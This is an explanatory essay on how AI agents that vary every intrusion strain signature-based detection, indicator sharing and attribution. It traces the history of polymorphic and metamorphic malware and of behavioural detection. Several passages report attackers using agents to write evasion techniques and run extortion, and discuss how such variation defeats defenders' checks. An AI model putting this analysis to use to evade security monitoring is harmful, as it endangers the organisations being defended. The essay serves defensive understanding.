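# Detecting and attributing attacks when every malicious AI agent behaves differently

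## Why does defence depend on attacks repeating themselves?

Defenders recognise computer attacks largely by matching them to attacks seen before. A virus scanner compares the files on a laptop with patterns from known malicious files, and a company's firewall refuses connections from addresses used in earlier break-ins. Investigators also look for matches after an attack, and suspect a single intruder when the same unusual program turns up in two victims' networks. AI agents make this matching harder because they can write new code and choose new steps for every target. Security companies and researchers disagree about how much of it will still work.

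### The basic terms

An *agent* is a language model that pursues a goal by choosing and running actions through software tools. For example, when a programmer asks a coding assistant why a website is slow, the assistant might open files, run tests and try a fix. The model itself produces only text. The software around it, called the *harness*, gives the model its tools, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. Here, the harness is the assistant application on the programmer's laptop. An *instance* is one running copy of an agent, with its own task, history and surroundings. If two colleagues open the same assistant in the morning, they start two instances, which by noon have read different files and tried different things even though the model and harness are identical.

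Attackers use agents too. CyberScoop reported that in late June 2026 an intruder tracked by the security company Sysdig as JadePuffer carried out an extortion attack. An agent did much of the work, but not every step, in an attack that ran from reconnaissance through credential theft and data encryption to the ransom note.

*Telemetry* means the records that a defender's systems keep of activity on them, such as the list of recent sign-ins that a webmail service shows its users. Companies also collect firewall logs, command histories and many other records. A *signature* is a fixed pattern, such as a sequence of bytes, used to recognise a known attack. The virus scanner on a home computer holds a large number of signatures. An *indicator* (short for indicator of compromise) is a trace of an attack that one defender can share with another, such as the web address a bank circulates for a page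 that imitates its login screen.

A *technique* is a characteristic method of attack, such as emailing someone a malicious attachment. Security professionals refer to tactics, techniques and procedures as TTPs. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* about ATT&CK, its public catalogue of attackers' behaviour, distinguishes the three: a tactic is the reason for an action (getting credentials), a technique is the way of doing it (dumping the credentials that a system stores), and a procedure is a specific implementation, including the program the attacker ran.

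*Attribution* means working out who or what is responsible for an attack, as when a card company traces a run of small fraudulent payments to one gang. Attacks by AI agents raise two such questions, which *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes: who is behind the intrusion, and which model in which harness is carrying it out.

### Three activities that need recurrence

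Detection by signature or indicator matches events in the telemetry to known patterns. Defenders share those patterns with the next likely victims and use them to attribute separate events to one source. Detection, sharing and attribution all depend on patterns recurring, because a pattern that appears only once can't help defenders detect a later attack, protect another victim or link two events.

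Sharing threat information is useful because attacks repeat themselves. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, adopts the security specialist Tony Sager's slogan that one organisation's detection should become another's prevention. According to the guide, this works best within an industry, because its members often face attackers who use common techniques against the same types of system. Much of the sharing is automated. *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem* (Galloway, Chang and colleagues) follows an indicator from the submission of a suspicious file, through a test run in an isolated environment, to sharing among vendors and finally blocking. Attribution depends just as heavily on repetition, because it presupposes, according to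 *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), that each adversary leaves a recognisable operational fingerprint.

In SANS's *Security Intelligence* (2009), Michael Cloppert, an incident responder at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, argued that attackers repeat themselves because people have habits and nobody has infinite resources. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) turned this into an economic claim. For an intrusion to be worth its cost, "adversaries must re-use tools and infrastructure", and defenders can exploit each repetition.

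The evidence is a case from Lockheed Martin's own network. In March 2009, somebody sent employees three malicious emails within three weeks. Each had an attachment that would install a backdoor, a program that lets an outsider in. The backdoor would then report to a *command server*, a machine that an attacker uses to direct compromised systems.

| | 3 March | 4 March | 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
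| Subject of the email | Aerospace committee nominations | Missile defence conference | Celebrities without makeup |
| Sender's account | First account | First account | Second account |
| Address from which the sender connected | First address | Second address | Second address |
| Flaw in the victim's software | Known PDF flaw, no patch yet | Same PDF flaw | PowerPoint flaw unknown to Microsoft |
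| Encryption of the hidden program | Simple algorithm, first key | Same algorithm, first key | Same algorithm, second key |
| Installer and backdoor | Original version | Identical | Identical |
| Command server | Original server | Same | Same |

The third email exploited a flaw that neither the vendor nor any defender had known about, so no signature for the exploit could have existed. The team still blocked the email and tied it to the earlier two, because the sender had changed the exploit but reused parts that were easier to replace. Hutchins and colleagues chose the case to advertise their method, and they describe the overlap on 23 March as minimal. Four things linked the emails: a connecting address, an encryption routine, an installer with its backdoor, and a server. If the intruder had replaced those too, the team would have found nothing to match in this evidence.

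Naming the culprit matters little in either text. Cloppert wrote that it hardly matters whether the same person is behind each attempt, so long as the profile helps to predict and detect the next one. Linking events is a modest form of attribution, and naming a person or state requires further evidence.

### Layers, and what it costs to change them

Like most attacks, the March 2009 emails repeated in some respects and differed in others. An attack can repeat or differ at several layers: the bytes of its files, the commands the attacker runs, the order of the steps, the tools, the servers and accounts behind it, and its objectives. Saying that every attack is different therefore means little without specifying the layer.

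The layers also differ in how much trouble a change causes the attacker. The security analyst David Bianco made this point in a blog post of 1 March 2013, with a diagram he called the Pyramid of Pain. He extended it six days later in *What Do You Get When You Cross a Pyramid With A Chain?* (2013). The "pain" is what an attacker suffers when a defender blocks a given type of indicator.

File hashes form the base. A hash is a short code computed from a whole file, and changing one bit of the file produces an unrelated code. A hash therefore identifies a file almost without error, but an attacker can evade it with almost no effort by altering the file. IP addresses, the numbers that locate machines on the internet, come next, since an attacker can switch to others or hide behind an anonymising service. A domain name is slightly harder to change because somebody must register it, pay for it (possibly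 with stolen money) and host it.

Network and host artefacts, the small peculiarities that a tool leaves in traffic or on a machine, are in the middle. Bianco gives the example of a scanning program whose identifying string is off by a single space. If defenders block that string, the attacker has to work out what gave the program away, which takes effort even if the fix is trivial. Tools are above artefacts. An attacker who loses a tool has to find or write another and learn to use it well. Techniques are at the top, and an attacker whose techniques no longer work must learn new ways of behaving or give up.

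| Layer | Nearest level of the pyramid | What a change demands |
|---|---|---|
| File bytes | Hashes | Altering a single bit |
| Servers and accounts | IP addresses, domain names | Renting, registering or stealing others |
| Commands | Network and host artefacts | Finding the tell-tale detail and reworking the tool |
| Tools | Tools | Research, development and practice |
| Order of steps | Techniques | Learning a new way of working |
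| Objectives | None | Wanting something else |

The pyramid fits only loosely. A command can indicate either a tool or a technique, depending on how distinctive it is. The pyramid also has no level for objectives, although these may be the hardest thing for an attacker to vary. An attacker who wants to hold a company's data to ransom has to take the data or lock it at some point.

*Operationalizing Cyber Threat Intelligence with GraphRAG* (2026) estimates that an attacker needs under an hour to replace a hash, days for a network artefact, weeks for a tool and months for techniques. These are rules of thumb, and they do not always follow the pyramid's order. The same list gives 24 to 48 hours for an IP address but only minutes for a domain name, which sits higher on the pyramid. Practitioners have still accepted the general pattern. In 2023, MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense released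 a method that builds on the pyramid, and *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) restates its lesson that the higher up the pyramid a defender can detect an attack, the more effort the attacker needs to evade detection.

Defenders also have to work to keep up with attackers. A defender tracking an attacker's addresses may have to follow hundreds of them, each used only briefly, and sort through a fair number of false alarms, while the attacker can change addresses with little or no effort. Detecting techniques takes a large initial investment, but Bianco argued that each later detection takes the defender little effort, while the attacker has to do all the work of relearning every time.

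### What an agent adds

Most of what makes the upper levels expensive is skilled human time: research, development, practice. That is the cost which agents lower.

Automation is old, and so is malware that changes its own code in every copy. But earlier automated attacks mostly ran a fixed sequence, and a person had to update the rules when conditions changed. An agent revises its next action based on the last result. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of the field, draws this contrast. If a login fails or a program is missing, the agent can try something else, and what it tries depends on the network it is in. Some variation also arises without anyone intending it. Pasquini and colleagues attribute part of this to the agent's surroundings, what it has read beforehand, and the randomness with which a model picks its words. They attribute other differences to tendencies built into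 the model and the harness, and those differences do recur.

AI agents also make it cheaper to tailor attacks deliberately. Criminals have favoured ransomware partly because it earns money from almost any victim in the same way, whereas fitting an attack to each victim used to cost too much. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that an agent can read through a victim's documents and systems, judge what is valuable and adapt, at little extra cost per victim. An attacker who can afford thousands of attempts can profit even if few succeed. Their argument is more economic than empirical, but reports from the field are consistent with it. Sophos (2026), a security company, describes an operator whose agents took days to produce and repeatedly improve nearly 80 software modules and more than 70 evasion techniques, work that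 would have taken weeks by hand. The operator later used the results to steal data and deploy ransomware.

In the March 2009 table, the intruder kept the installer, the backdoor and the encryption routine, presumably because they worked and replacing them was tedious. An agent that writes software can replace all three between targets with modest effort. But somebody still has to pay for or steal a new server, even when programming is easier. So an agent can change several layers at once for each target, though some layers remain harder to change than others.

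Observers disagree about how far up the pyramid the damage reaches. Virtualization Review's *Pyramid of Pain and AI* (2026) holds that the bottom is breaking down because addresses, domains and hashes go stale before analysts can label them. Even before agents, there were too many malicious files to handle by hand, and the article puts the number of new ones at roughly 560,000 a day. It recommends detecting techniques, as Bianco did in 2013, but with more urgency. Splunk's *How Agentic AI Reshapes Security Economics* also finds the pyramid still valid and identifies speed as the main strain, since attacks that once took days or weeks now finish in minutes. Sophos adds that intruders still need a way in, still move from machine to machine and still take data out through channels that a defender can observe. Splunk and Sophos both sell detection products, so they have a reason to say that detection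 works, but that doesn't change whether intruders need to take these steps.

Some evidence suggests that techniques still recur. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, examined accounts that had misused its models and mapped 13,873 actions to 482 techniques in MITRE's existing catalogue, an average of about 29 actions per technique. This repetition partly reflects the method, since sorting actions into an existing catalogue produces existing categories. Two actions listed under the same technique may also look so different in telemetry that a rule written for one misses the other.

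This kind of repetition can also help detection while making attribution harder. Balassone and colleagues warn that if many attackers rent the same agent, their methods may converge, particularly in the early phases of an intrusion. A defender would then recognise the method but learn little about who was using it. Defenders might mistake separate attackers for one group because the same model plans their steps. They might also fail to link one attacker's intrusions because the files and servers change with each target.

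### New is different from normal-looking

Discussions of AI attacks often conflate two claims, either of which can be true without the other. The first is that an attack is new to the defender, meaning that it matches no existing signature, indicator or known technique. The second is that it looks like normal activity, meaning that it leaves telemetry like that of legitimate users and programs. Zhuo and colleagues make both claims in a single sentence, which describes agents that vary their methods and also act as authenticated users would.

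Many familiar attacks look like normal activity. Cloppert noted in 2009 that reconnaissance is often indistinguishable from ordinary browsing, because the attacker visits the company's website and downloads its public documents. In "living off the land" attacks, intruders use programs already on the victim's machines, so detection depends on inferring intent from actions that an administrator might also take, as Red Hot Cyber observes. Virtualization Review describes a recent attack, ConsentFix, in which the victim signs in on a genuine Microsoft page and is then tricked into handing over a code that gives the attacker access. Defenders know this attack well enough to have named it, but to monitoring software outside the browser it resembles a harmless web session.

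An attack can also be new and still conspicuous. If a program that nobody has ever seen starts encrypting every file on a server at three in the morning, it matches no signature, but comparing the server's activity with that of an ordinary night reveals the attack immediately.

Varying an agent's behaviour most directly defeats the comparison with past attacks. The effect on the comparison with normal activity is harder to predict. An agent that tries unusual things on every network may well do something that no employee there would do, but if it confines itself to what employees do, it has fewer ways to vary its behaviour.

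## How did defenders cope with malware that changed in every copy?

In the late 1980s, virus writers began altering their programs from one copy to the next so that no single signature would match every copy. Antivirus companies kept up for roughly two decades, mostly by looking for whatever the attacker could not change without breaking the malware. They did so even though theorists had already proved perfect detection impossible.

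### From exact copies to mutation engines

A computer virus spreads by copying itself into other programs. The first viruses made exact copies, which made them easy to detect. Nachenberg (1997), in *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution*, describes how an analyst picked out a sequence of instructions that appeared in every copy of a virus and nowhere else, and the scanner searched files for that sequence. This became slow as the number of known viruses grew. Almost every virus ran as soon as its host program started, so scanners saved time by checking only the instructions reachable from the program's starting point.

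Virus writers responded with encryption. *Hunting for Metamorphic* (Ször and Ferrie, 2001) names Cascade as one of the first viruses for DOS, an early PC operating system, to use it. An encrypted virus has a scrambled body and a decryptor, a routine that unscrambles the body when the program runs. Most such viruses used a new key for each infection, so the body looked different every time. But the decryptor had to stay unscrambled for the processor to run it, and it was identical in every copy, so scanners searched for it instead. Because most decryptors were short, their signatures were short too and sometimes matched innocent programs. Scanners therefore added a second check, which tried to break the encryption, usually a simple one, and examine the body.

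Virus writers then began to vary the decryptor as well, which makes a virus *polymorphic*. The 1260 virus of 1990 is usually considered the first. Soon afterwards, a virus writer known as Dark Avenger released the Mutation Engine, a component that others could use to make their own viruses polymorphic. A mutation engine generates a new decryptor for each infection, with different instructions that do the same job. According to Nachenberg, the more complex engines could produce "billions of billions of billions" of different decryptors.

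At first, scanners couldn't reliably detect these viruses. Ször and Ferrie recount tests by the researcher Vesselin Bontchev in which most products missed some files infected with Mutation Engine viruses, occasionally as many as 10%. If the user restores the detected files from backups while the missed copies keep spreading, a growing share of the remaining infections will be ones the scanner can't detect. Eventually every file on the machine could be infected without the scanner reporting anything.

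Companies wrote a separate detection program for each difficult virus. Writing one took days or months, according to Symantec's *Understanding and Managing Polymorphic Viruses* (1996). These programs also tended to raise false alarms, because a decryptor that can take almost any form will sometimes resemble legitimate code.

### Letting the virus unpack itself

The solution was to stop examining the decryptor and run it. Nachenberg, who worked at Symantec, calls the method generic decryption. It works like this:

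1. The scanner loads the suspect file into an emulator, a simulated computer in which the file can do no harm.
2. The emulator executes the file from its starting point. If a polymorphic virus has infected the file, these instructions lead to the decryptor.
3. The decryptor unscrambles the body and writes it into the simulated memory.
4. At intervals, the scanner searches the altered parts of that memory for ordinary signatures.
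5. The scanner stops when it finds a match, or when a control module decides that it has run the file for long enough.

Polymorphic viruses kept the same body under the encryption and had to decrypt it before they could spread. However complex the encryption was, a scanner could wait until the virus had decrypted itself and then detect the body. This method also let an analyst add detection within minutes or hours for a mutation engine that might have taken a virus writer weeks or months to build.

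The hard part was deciding when to stop emulating a program. Nachenberg estimates that five minutes of emulation per program would catch almost every polymorphic virus, but no user would wait that long. Emulating fifteen instructions per program would be quick but would miss a virus that began with a run of instructions that did nothing. The emulator also had to resemble the victim's machine. Ször and Ferrie mention viruses that replicated only on certain days, so a laboratory that tested its scanner on a Sunday could miss samples active from Monday to Friday. Another virus did nothing without an internet connection.

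### Rewriting the whole body

*Metamorphic* viruses lack the fixed body that generic decryption relied on. They rewrite all their code in each generation, for example by replacing instructions with equivalents, reordering them or adding ones that have no effect. A scanner can take a snapshot of a polymorphic virus when its complete, unchanging body is in memory, but Ször and Ferrie point out that a complex metamorphic virus never has such a body in memory.

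The number of possible variants is a poor guide to how hard a virus is to detect. The Ghost virus shuffled the order of its ten subroutines, which gives 10! = 3,628,800 possible versions. Ordinary search strings could still find it because the subroutines themselves did not change.

Zmist, which appeared in 2001, was a far harder case. It took a host program apart, moved the pieces aside, inserted its own instructions among them and rebuilt the program so that it still ran. Simile followed in March 2002, and *Striking Similarities* (Perriot, Ferrie and Ször, 2002) introduced it as the latest development in metamorphic code.

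Even these viruses had some constant features. The encrypted form of Zmist enlarged one section of the program in memory by at least 32 kilobytes without enlarging it on disk. This was a useful but unreliable clue, because legitimate compressed programs do the same. Some other metamorphic viruses executed the same core instructions in the same order, with only filler in between, so a scanner could discard the filler and check the order of what remained. The instructions of a virus called ACG varied too much for this method. But one class of its variants always passed the same values when calling the operating system, so an emulator could pause at that call and inspect them. Recognising a virus by its requests to the operating system is close to behavioural detection.

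All this took time and computing power. Ször and Ferrie complain that detecting just one such virus could slow a scanner by 5 to 15%, even if the virus existed only in laboratories.

Later attackers found a simpler way to vary their malware, which was to keep the generator on their own server. The Storm malware, which spread by email in 2007, is a well-known example. F-Secure's *What's the deal with prevalence* describes malware whose distribution server automatically built each copy on demand with a slightly different key, so that every sample found in the wild was unique. An older virus carried its engine with it, so a patient analyst could take the engine apart and work out everything it might produce. Ször and Ferrie describe a virus called Memorial that could build only 96 decryptor patterns, and some scanners still missed a few copies because nobody had studied its generator closely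 enough. When the generator stays on the attacker's server, analysts see only its output.

### Why no detector can be perfect

Fred Cohen, who was the first to treat computer viruses formally, proved that no program can always correctly tell whether a given program is a virus (Cohen 1984, *Cure of Computer Viruses*).

Suppose that somebody has built a perfect detector D. Given any program P, it always answers, with D(P) = 1 if P is a virus and D(P) = 0 if not. Now write a program C that runs D on C's own code and then does the opposite of what D predicts. If D(C) = 1, C exits harmlessly. If D(C) = 0, C infects another program. Let V(P) be the truth, so that V(P) = 1 exactly when P infects other programs. By construction,

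V(C) = 1 − D(C).

D is therefore wrong about C whichever answer it gives, and it can't be perfect. The argument doesn't depend on how D works, so it applies to every possible detector.

*On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) reaches the same conclusion through the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever finish. Evans takes any program P, redirects whatever it writes to a temporary copy so that it can't infect anything, and adds a real infection at the end. The combined program is a virus exactly when P finishes. A perfect virus detector could therefore be used to determine which programs finish, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do that.

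Cohen also showed that no program can always tell whether two variants of a virus are equivalent. His attempt to extend the result from a program's appearance to its behaviour is less rigorous. A compiler, which translates source code into a program, can compile a new version of itself, which makes it a virus under his definition. Whether it is about to do harm depends on its input, so judging its behaviour requires judging that input by its appearance, which is the original problem.

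Cohen's proof constructs a program tailored to defeat each detector, which leaves open whether every individual virus has some detector that handles it correctly. In 2000 David Chess and Steve White gave a stronger result by describing a virus that no detector can handle without error, because the virus can evolve into a version containing whichever detector the defender uses. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) ranks the two theorems among the most important in the classic theory of computer viruses.

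Even detecting only known viruses, rather than all possible ones, can be hard. *Reliable Identification of Bounded-Length Viruses Is NP-Complete* (Spinellis, 2003) considers a detector that only has to recognise the descendants of one known virus of limited length. Finding a fixed pattern of M bytes in a program of N bytes takes at most about N + M steps, but reliably identifying a virus that mutates is at least as hard as satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a formula's variables can be set to true or false so that the formula is true. No known algorithm solves every case of satisfiability quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

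The proof builds a virus that solves the problem over successive generations. Each copy carries a counter, which starts at 0, and a flag, which starts as false. When the virus replicates, it reads the counter's binary digits as an assignment of true and false to the formula's variables, and sets the flag to true if the formula holds. Once true, the flag stays true. The virus then adds 1 to the counter and passes both to the new copy. Spinellis's example uses the formula "(x₀ or x₁) and not x₀", which has two variables and so 2² = 4 assignments.

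| Counter in this copy | Flag in this copy | x₀ | x₁ | Does the formula hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | False | False | False | No |
| 1 | False | True | False | No |
| 2 | False | False | True | Yes |
| 3 | True | True | True | No |
| 4 | True | – | – | All assignments tested |

If the formula has N variables, the virus family has tried every assignment when the counter reaches 2^N. Suppose a detector must decide whether one program, the copy with counter 2^N and flag true, descends from the original virus. It does if and only if some assignment satisfies the formula. A detector that always answered correctly and quickly would therefore solve satisfiability quickly.

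Both proofs concern the worst case and assume that the scanner must be right every time. Spinellis shows that detection becomes much easier when the defender relaxes that demand. A scanner could report any program containing this virus's replication routine, whatever its counter and flag. It would raise some false alarms, since some of the programs it reported could never have descended from the original. But an innocent program has no reason to contain the routine, so nobody would mind, and the scan takes time proportional to the length of the file. Real scanners rely on the same kind of shortcut. Spinellis leaves open the worrying possibility that mutation could improve until any pattern loose enough to catch the variants also catches a lot of legitimate software.

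Cohen wrote that any particular virus can be detected, but that no single scheme can detect them all. Evans adds that a defender can restrict a program without classifying it, for instance by letting it write only to temporary copies of files. He also sees no theoretical bar to a perfect system that watches programs as they run and interrupts known kinds of malicious behaviour. This is compatible with Cohen's argument, which is about predicting what a program will do, because a monitor only has to stop an action when it begins. It is still hard to define malicious actions without also forbidding useful ones.

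I think people often read too much into these theorems. They hold for AI agents just as they held for the crude viruses of the 1980s, which scanners still caught easily. How often a detector fails against the attacks it actually meets has to be measured.

### What an attack has to keep

A worm can't vary as freely as a virus inside a file, which can take almost any form as long as it runs. A worm spreads over a network by sending other machines data that triggers a specific flaw in their software, and the flaw determines part of that data.

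Newsome, Karp and Song built *Polygraph* (2005) to detect worms by the bytes that stay the same in every copy. They examined more than fifteen known flaws and found that, for nearly all of them, a working attack had to contain certain fixed bytes. An attack on one flaw in the Apache web server, for example, needed the usual keywords of a web request, the same header twice, and a value that diverted the server to the attacker's code. Each piece may appear in innocent traffic, but the combination is rare. Polygraph takes several samples of a worm, extracts the strings they share and combines them into one signature.

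To make the test hard, Newsome and colleagues put random values in every byte of their worms that could vary. They ran the signatures against 125,301 web requests recorded at an Intel laboratory. All the signatures in the table caught every sample of the Apache worm, but they differed greatly in how often they flagged innocent requests. The last column converts the reported rates into numbers of requests.

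| Signature | False alarms | Requests wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Longest shared string | 92.5% | About 115,900 |
| Best single string | 0.008% | 10 |
| All shared strings, in any order | 0.0024% | 3 |
| All shared strings, in a fixed order | 0.0008% | 1 |

The longest shared string did badly because it was the version label found in almost every web request. The combined signatures for a second worm, which attacked a widely used name server, raised no false alarms in a million requests.

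Polygraph needed at least three samples of the same worm. With two, the signature included strings that the samples shared only by chance, and missed all the worm's other copies. Collecting three samples was fairly easy with a worm, which might send thousands of copies within hours, but would be much harder with an attack that happens once.

Another approach from 2005, the semantics-aware detection of Mihai Christodorescu and colleagues, looks for code that behaves like known malicious code. An analyst describes a malicious routine, such as a loop that decrypts a stretch of memory, as a template that does not specify registers or exact instructions. A program matches if part of it has the same effect. This method can detect malware despite several common disguises, including renamed registers and added filler, but someone still has to write a template for each kind of behaviour.

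Song, Locasto and colleagues were much more pessimistic in *On the Infeasibility of Modeling Polymorphic Shellcode* (2007). Shellcode is the short program that an attack injects into vulnerable software, and in its polymorphic form it begins with a decryptor. The researchers generated 10,000 decryptors with each of six publicly available engines and scored their variety on a scale where random bytes get 1.00. The scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.91. Some engines left obvious marks. Every decryptor from an engine called CLET contained the same nine-byte string, although its decryptors were otherwise among the most varied. But the marks differed between engines, so a signature for one engine was little help in detecting decryptors from another.

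Song and colleagues then looked beyond existing engines for ten-byte sequences that modify nearby code, as a decryptor does. Their search method generated new candidates from successful ones. After several weeks, it had found about two million distinct sequences and was still finding more. The bytes showed almost no overall pattern. The researchers concluded that defenders would do better to model normal traffic than to model attacks.

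The evidence is somewhat weaker than the paper's title suggests. There are 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, possible ten-byte sequences, so two million is a tiny sample. The paper also acknowledges that many of the sequences are not full working decryptors. Still, it makes a convincing case that defenders can't list every decryptor in advance.

This is compatible with Polygraph, because the two papers cover different parts of an attack. Song and colleagues looked at the decryptor, which the attacker writes and can vary almost freely. Polygraph uses strings that are mainly required by the victim's software, which the attacker can't control. Defenders could also recognise the decryptor by running it, as antivirus scanners had done a decade earlier. Polychronakis, Anagnostakis and Markatos used emulation to do this on network traffic in *Network-Level Polymorphic Shellcode Detection Using Emulation*.

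### When being unique is suspicious

Once servers were generating a new file for every victim, defenders began to use a file's novelty as a clue. Cohen had suggested the principle in 1984, when he noted that an event that is rare in normal use carries a lot of information when it occurs. In the standard measure, an event of probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so something that happens once in a thousand times carries about ten bits and something that happens half the time carries one.

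Defenders can soon write a signature for malware that stays the same. Changing it for every victim helps it evade signatures but makes each copy unique, whereas popular legitimate programs have identical copies on millions of machines. Symantec's *Reputation-Based Security* describes a product that checked each downloaded program against records of how many users had it and when a user first encountered it. Symantec says this works very well against threats aimed at few users, though it was selling the product.

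However, rarity alone is weak evidence that a file is malicious, because much harmless software is rare too. *Large Scale Identification of Malicious Singleton Files* studied files found on exactly one machine, counting two files as different if they differed by even a single bit. Harmless singletons outnumbered malicious ones by 80 to 1. If a scanner blocked every singleton, about 99% of the files it blocked would be harmless. A scanner that caught every malicious singleton and wrongly flagged only 1% of the harmless ones would still raise 80 false alarms for every 100 real detections.

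Many rare files remain unclassified. Trend Micro's *Exploring the Long Tail* tried to label 1,791,803 downloaded files as malicious or harmless using several sources. More than 83% were still unknown two years after they first appeared, and most of those had reached only one machine or a few. These figures cover files in general, so they don't give the share of malware that turns up on only one machine, which would more directly measure how common one-off attacks already are.

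Reputation systems improve on simple counting by considering which machines hold a file and what else those machines hold. *Polonium* (Chau, Nachenberg and colleagues, 2011) used 60 terabytes of file reports submitted to Symantec to build a network of about a billion nodes, in which each link connects a machine to a file it holds. Some files start with a known reputation, and an algorithm called belief propagation passes estimates back and forth along the links. A machine that holds several known malicious files looks careless or compromised, which lowers the reputation of the unknown files on it, and those files in turn affect the estimates for other machines that hold them. The system doesn't need to examine the code, so changing the code doesn't directly help the attacker.

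A later Symantec system, Aesop, judged unknown files by their links to known ones. According to *Guilt by Association*, it covered 119 million machines and 10.1 billion files. Among files that Symantec had left unlabelled for more than a week, Aesop gave early and correct verdicts on 99% of the harmless ones and 79% of the malicious ones. Any such system has little evidence for judging a file that appears on only one machine and has no known links to other files.

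### Which of these defences still work against agents

Polymorphic and metamorphic malware changed its code in each copy but kept the same behavior. Random changes to a program usually make it crash, so mutation engines made only changes that preserved what the program did. Defenders could identify that behavior by emulating the program, or by examining the order of its instructions and the values it passed to the operating system. An AI agent chooses each step in light of the last, so it can change its behavior as well, and two intrusions with the same goal may have few steps in common.

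Of these defenses, emulation loses the most effectiveness against AI agents. A polymorphic virus contains its whole plan, so running it in a safe environment reveals what it would do to the victim. An agent's plan may not be in any file, and if an analyst runs a captured harness in a laboratory, the model will produce a plan for the laboratory rather than for the victim's system. Malware that calls a language model while it runs poses the same problem.

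Agents resemble malware built on the attacker's server in that the source of the variation usually lies outside the victim's network. But if the attacker uses a commercial or open-weight model, the defender can often use the same one, give it similar tasks and observe what it tends to do, which wasn't possible with a criminal's private server. The model may behave differently with the attacker's prompts and harness, so this is less reliable than taking apart an old mutation engine.

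Of the older defenses, matching the bytes that the victim's software requires applies best to AI agents. An agent that exploits the Apache flaw has to send the same fixed bytes as any worm that exploits it, so a Polygraph signature for those bytes would catch it. But Polygraph learned signatures from repeated attacks on the same flaw, and an agent that picks a different flaw for each victim may never supply three samples for any one flaw.

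Defenders can also use rarity to detect new files written by AI agents. A reputation system will treat a tool that an agent has just written as suspicious because nobody has seen that file before. But an agent that uses only programs already on the machine adds no new file for the system to check, so defenders have to look for rare behavior in those programs.

Defenders may also no longer have the advantage of needing less time than attackers. In 1997 an analyst could undo months of a virus writer's work in an afternoon, because every virus that used the writer's engine shared its weaknesses. An agent's operator doesn't need to build an engine, and an analyst who works out how one intrusion was done may learn little about the next.

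## Can an attack be recognised by its behaviour?

*Behavioural detection* looks at what a program does instead of at its code: which files it opens, which other programs it starts and which machines it contacts. Defenders can also apply it to an intruder's commands, whether a person or an AI agent chose them.

There are two main ways to detect an attack by its behaviour. *Misuse detection* compares activity with descriptions of known bad behaviour, such as a word processor opening a command line and downloading a program. *Anomaly detection* compares activity with a record of normal behaviour and raises an alarm when the two differ too much. Anomaly detection has a long history of false alarms, but only it can work without any knowledge of earlier attacks, so it seems the natural defence against agents that do something different each time.

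### Learning what normal looks like

*A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) describes an influential anomaly detector based on the immune system, which can attack new germs because it distinguishes them from the body's own cells. The detector records *system calls*, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file. A complex program may never make the same long series of calls twice, but its code is fixed, so calls that occur close together tend to follow the same few patterns.

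Suppose that a program makes these eight calls in a normal run:

open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

(Here, mmap makes a file available in memory, and getrlimit asks how much of some resource the program may use.) The detector slides a window of four calls along this sequence, one call at a time. The first window contains open, read, mmap and mmap. From it, the detector learns that open can have read one place after it, and mmap two or three places after it. After the window has passed over the whole sequence, the detector has this record of normal behaviour:

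| Call | One place later | Two places later | Three places later |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | read, getrlimit | mmap | mmap, close |
| read | mmap | mmap | open |
| mmap | mmap, open, close | open, getrlimit | getrlimit, mmap |
| getrlimit | mmap | close | – |
| close | – | – | – |

Now suppose that in a later run the fourth call is open instead of mmap. Four pairs no longer fit the table:

- open has another open three places after it.
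- read has open two places after it.
- open has another open directly after it.
- open has getrlimit two places after it.

For a run of L calls and a window that looks k places ahead, the detector checks k(L − (k + 1)/2) pairs. Here L is 8 and k is 3, so it checks 3 × (8 − 2) = 18 pairs. Four of them are mismatches, which gives a mismatch rate of 4/18, or 22%.

Forrest and colleagues tried this on sendmail, a program that delivers email. They sent 112 artificial messages, chosen to cover as many normal uses as possible, and recorded over 1.5 million system calls. With windows of six calls, the record of normal behaviour had only about 1,500 entries. They then ran several attacks that the detector had no description of, and these produced mismatch rates between 0.3% and 4.2%.

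However, a harmless error, in which two accounts endlessly forwarded mail to each other, had a rate of 1.8%. That is six times the rate of the least conspicuous attack, so any threshold low enough to catch that attack would also have flagged the error. The researchers hadn't yet tested the detector on a working mail server, so the experiment is weak evidence of how many false alarms real mail would cause.

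They also noted that the method works only if normal behaviour is not too varied. If every possible sequence of six calls occurred in normal use, the detector could never find an anomaly. Sendmail met this condition easily because it does one job. The researchers did not expect to catch an intruder who had taken over another person's account, since the programs that person uses would still behave normally.

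### Describing what malware does

Misuse detection needs a description of malicious behaviour that still matches after small changes to the malware but doesn't match ordinary programs. A fixed sequence of system calls is too easy to evade, because a malware author can reorder calls that don't depend on one another or add irrelevant ones. *Effective and Efficient Malware Detection at the End Host* (Kolbitsch, Milani Comparetti and colleagues, 2009) instead uses *behaviour graphs*. Each node is a system call, and an arrow connects two calls when the second uses something the first produced. Calls not connected by arrows can come in any order.

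One of their graphs describes a malicious program that reads scrambled data stored inside itself, unscrambles it and writes the result over part of the Windows firewall. A program matches the graph only if it makes the relevant calls and writes the data that the malware's unscrambling routine would produce from what the program read. The researchers built their graphs automatically by running malware in an emulator. Their detector then checked programs as they ran on an ordinary computer.

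The detector used graphs built from six malware families and was tested on 263 other samples from the same families. It found 64% of them overall, but the rate was 92% for the 155 samples whose variants it had already seen and only 23% for the 108 from new variants. Some of those 108 were probably mislabelled and belonged to other families.

The detector raised no false alarms on five common programs, including two web browsers and Notepad. Without its more complex data checks, it flagged all five. Malicious and ordinary programs therefore made similar calls but differed in how data flowed between those calls.

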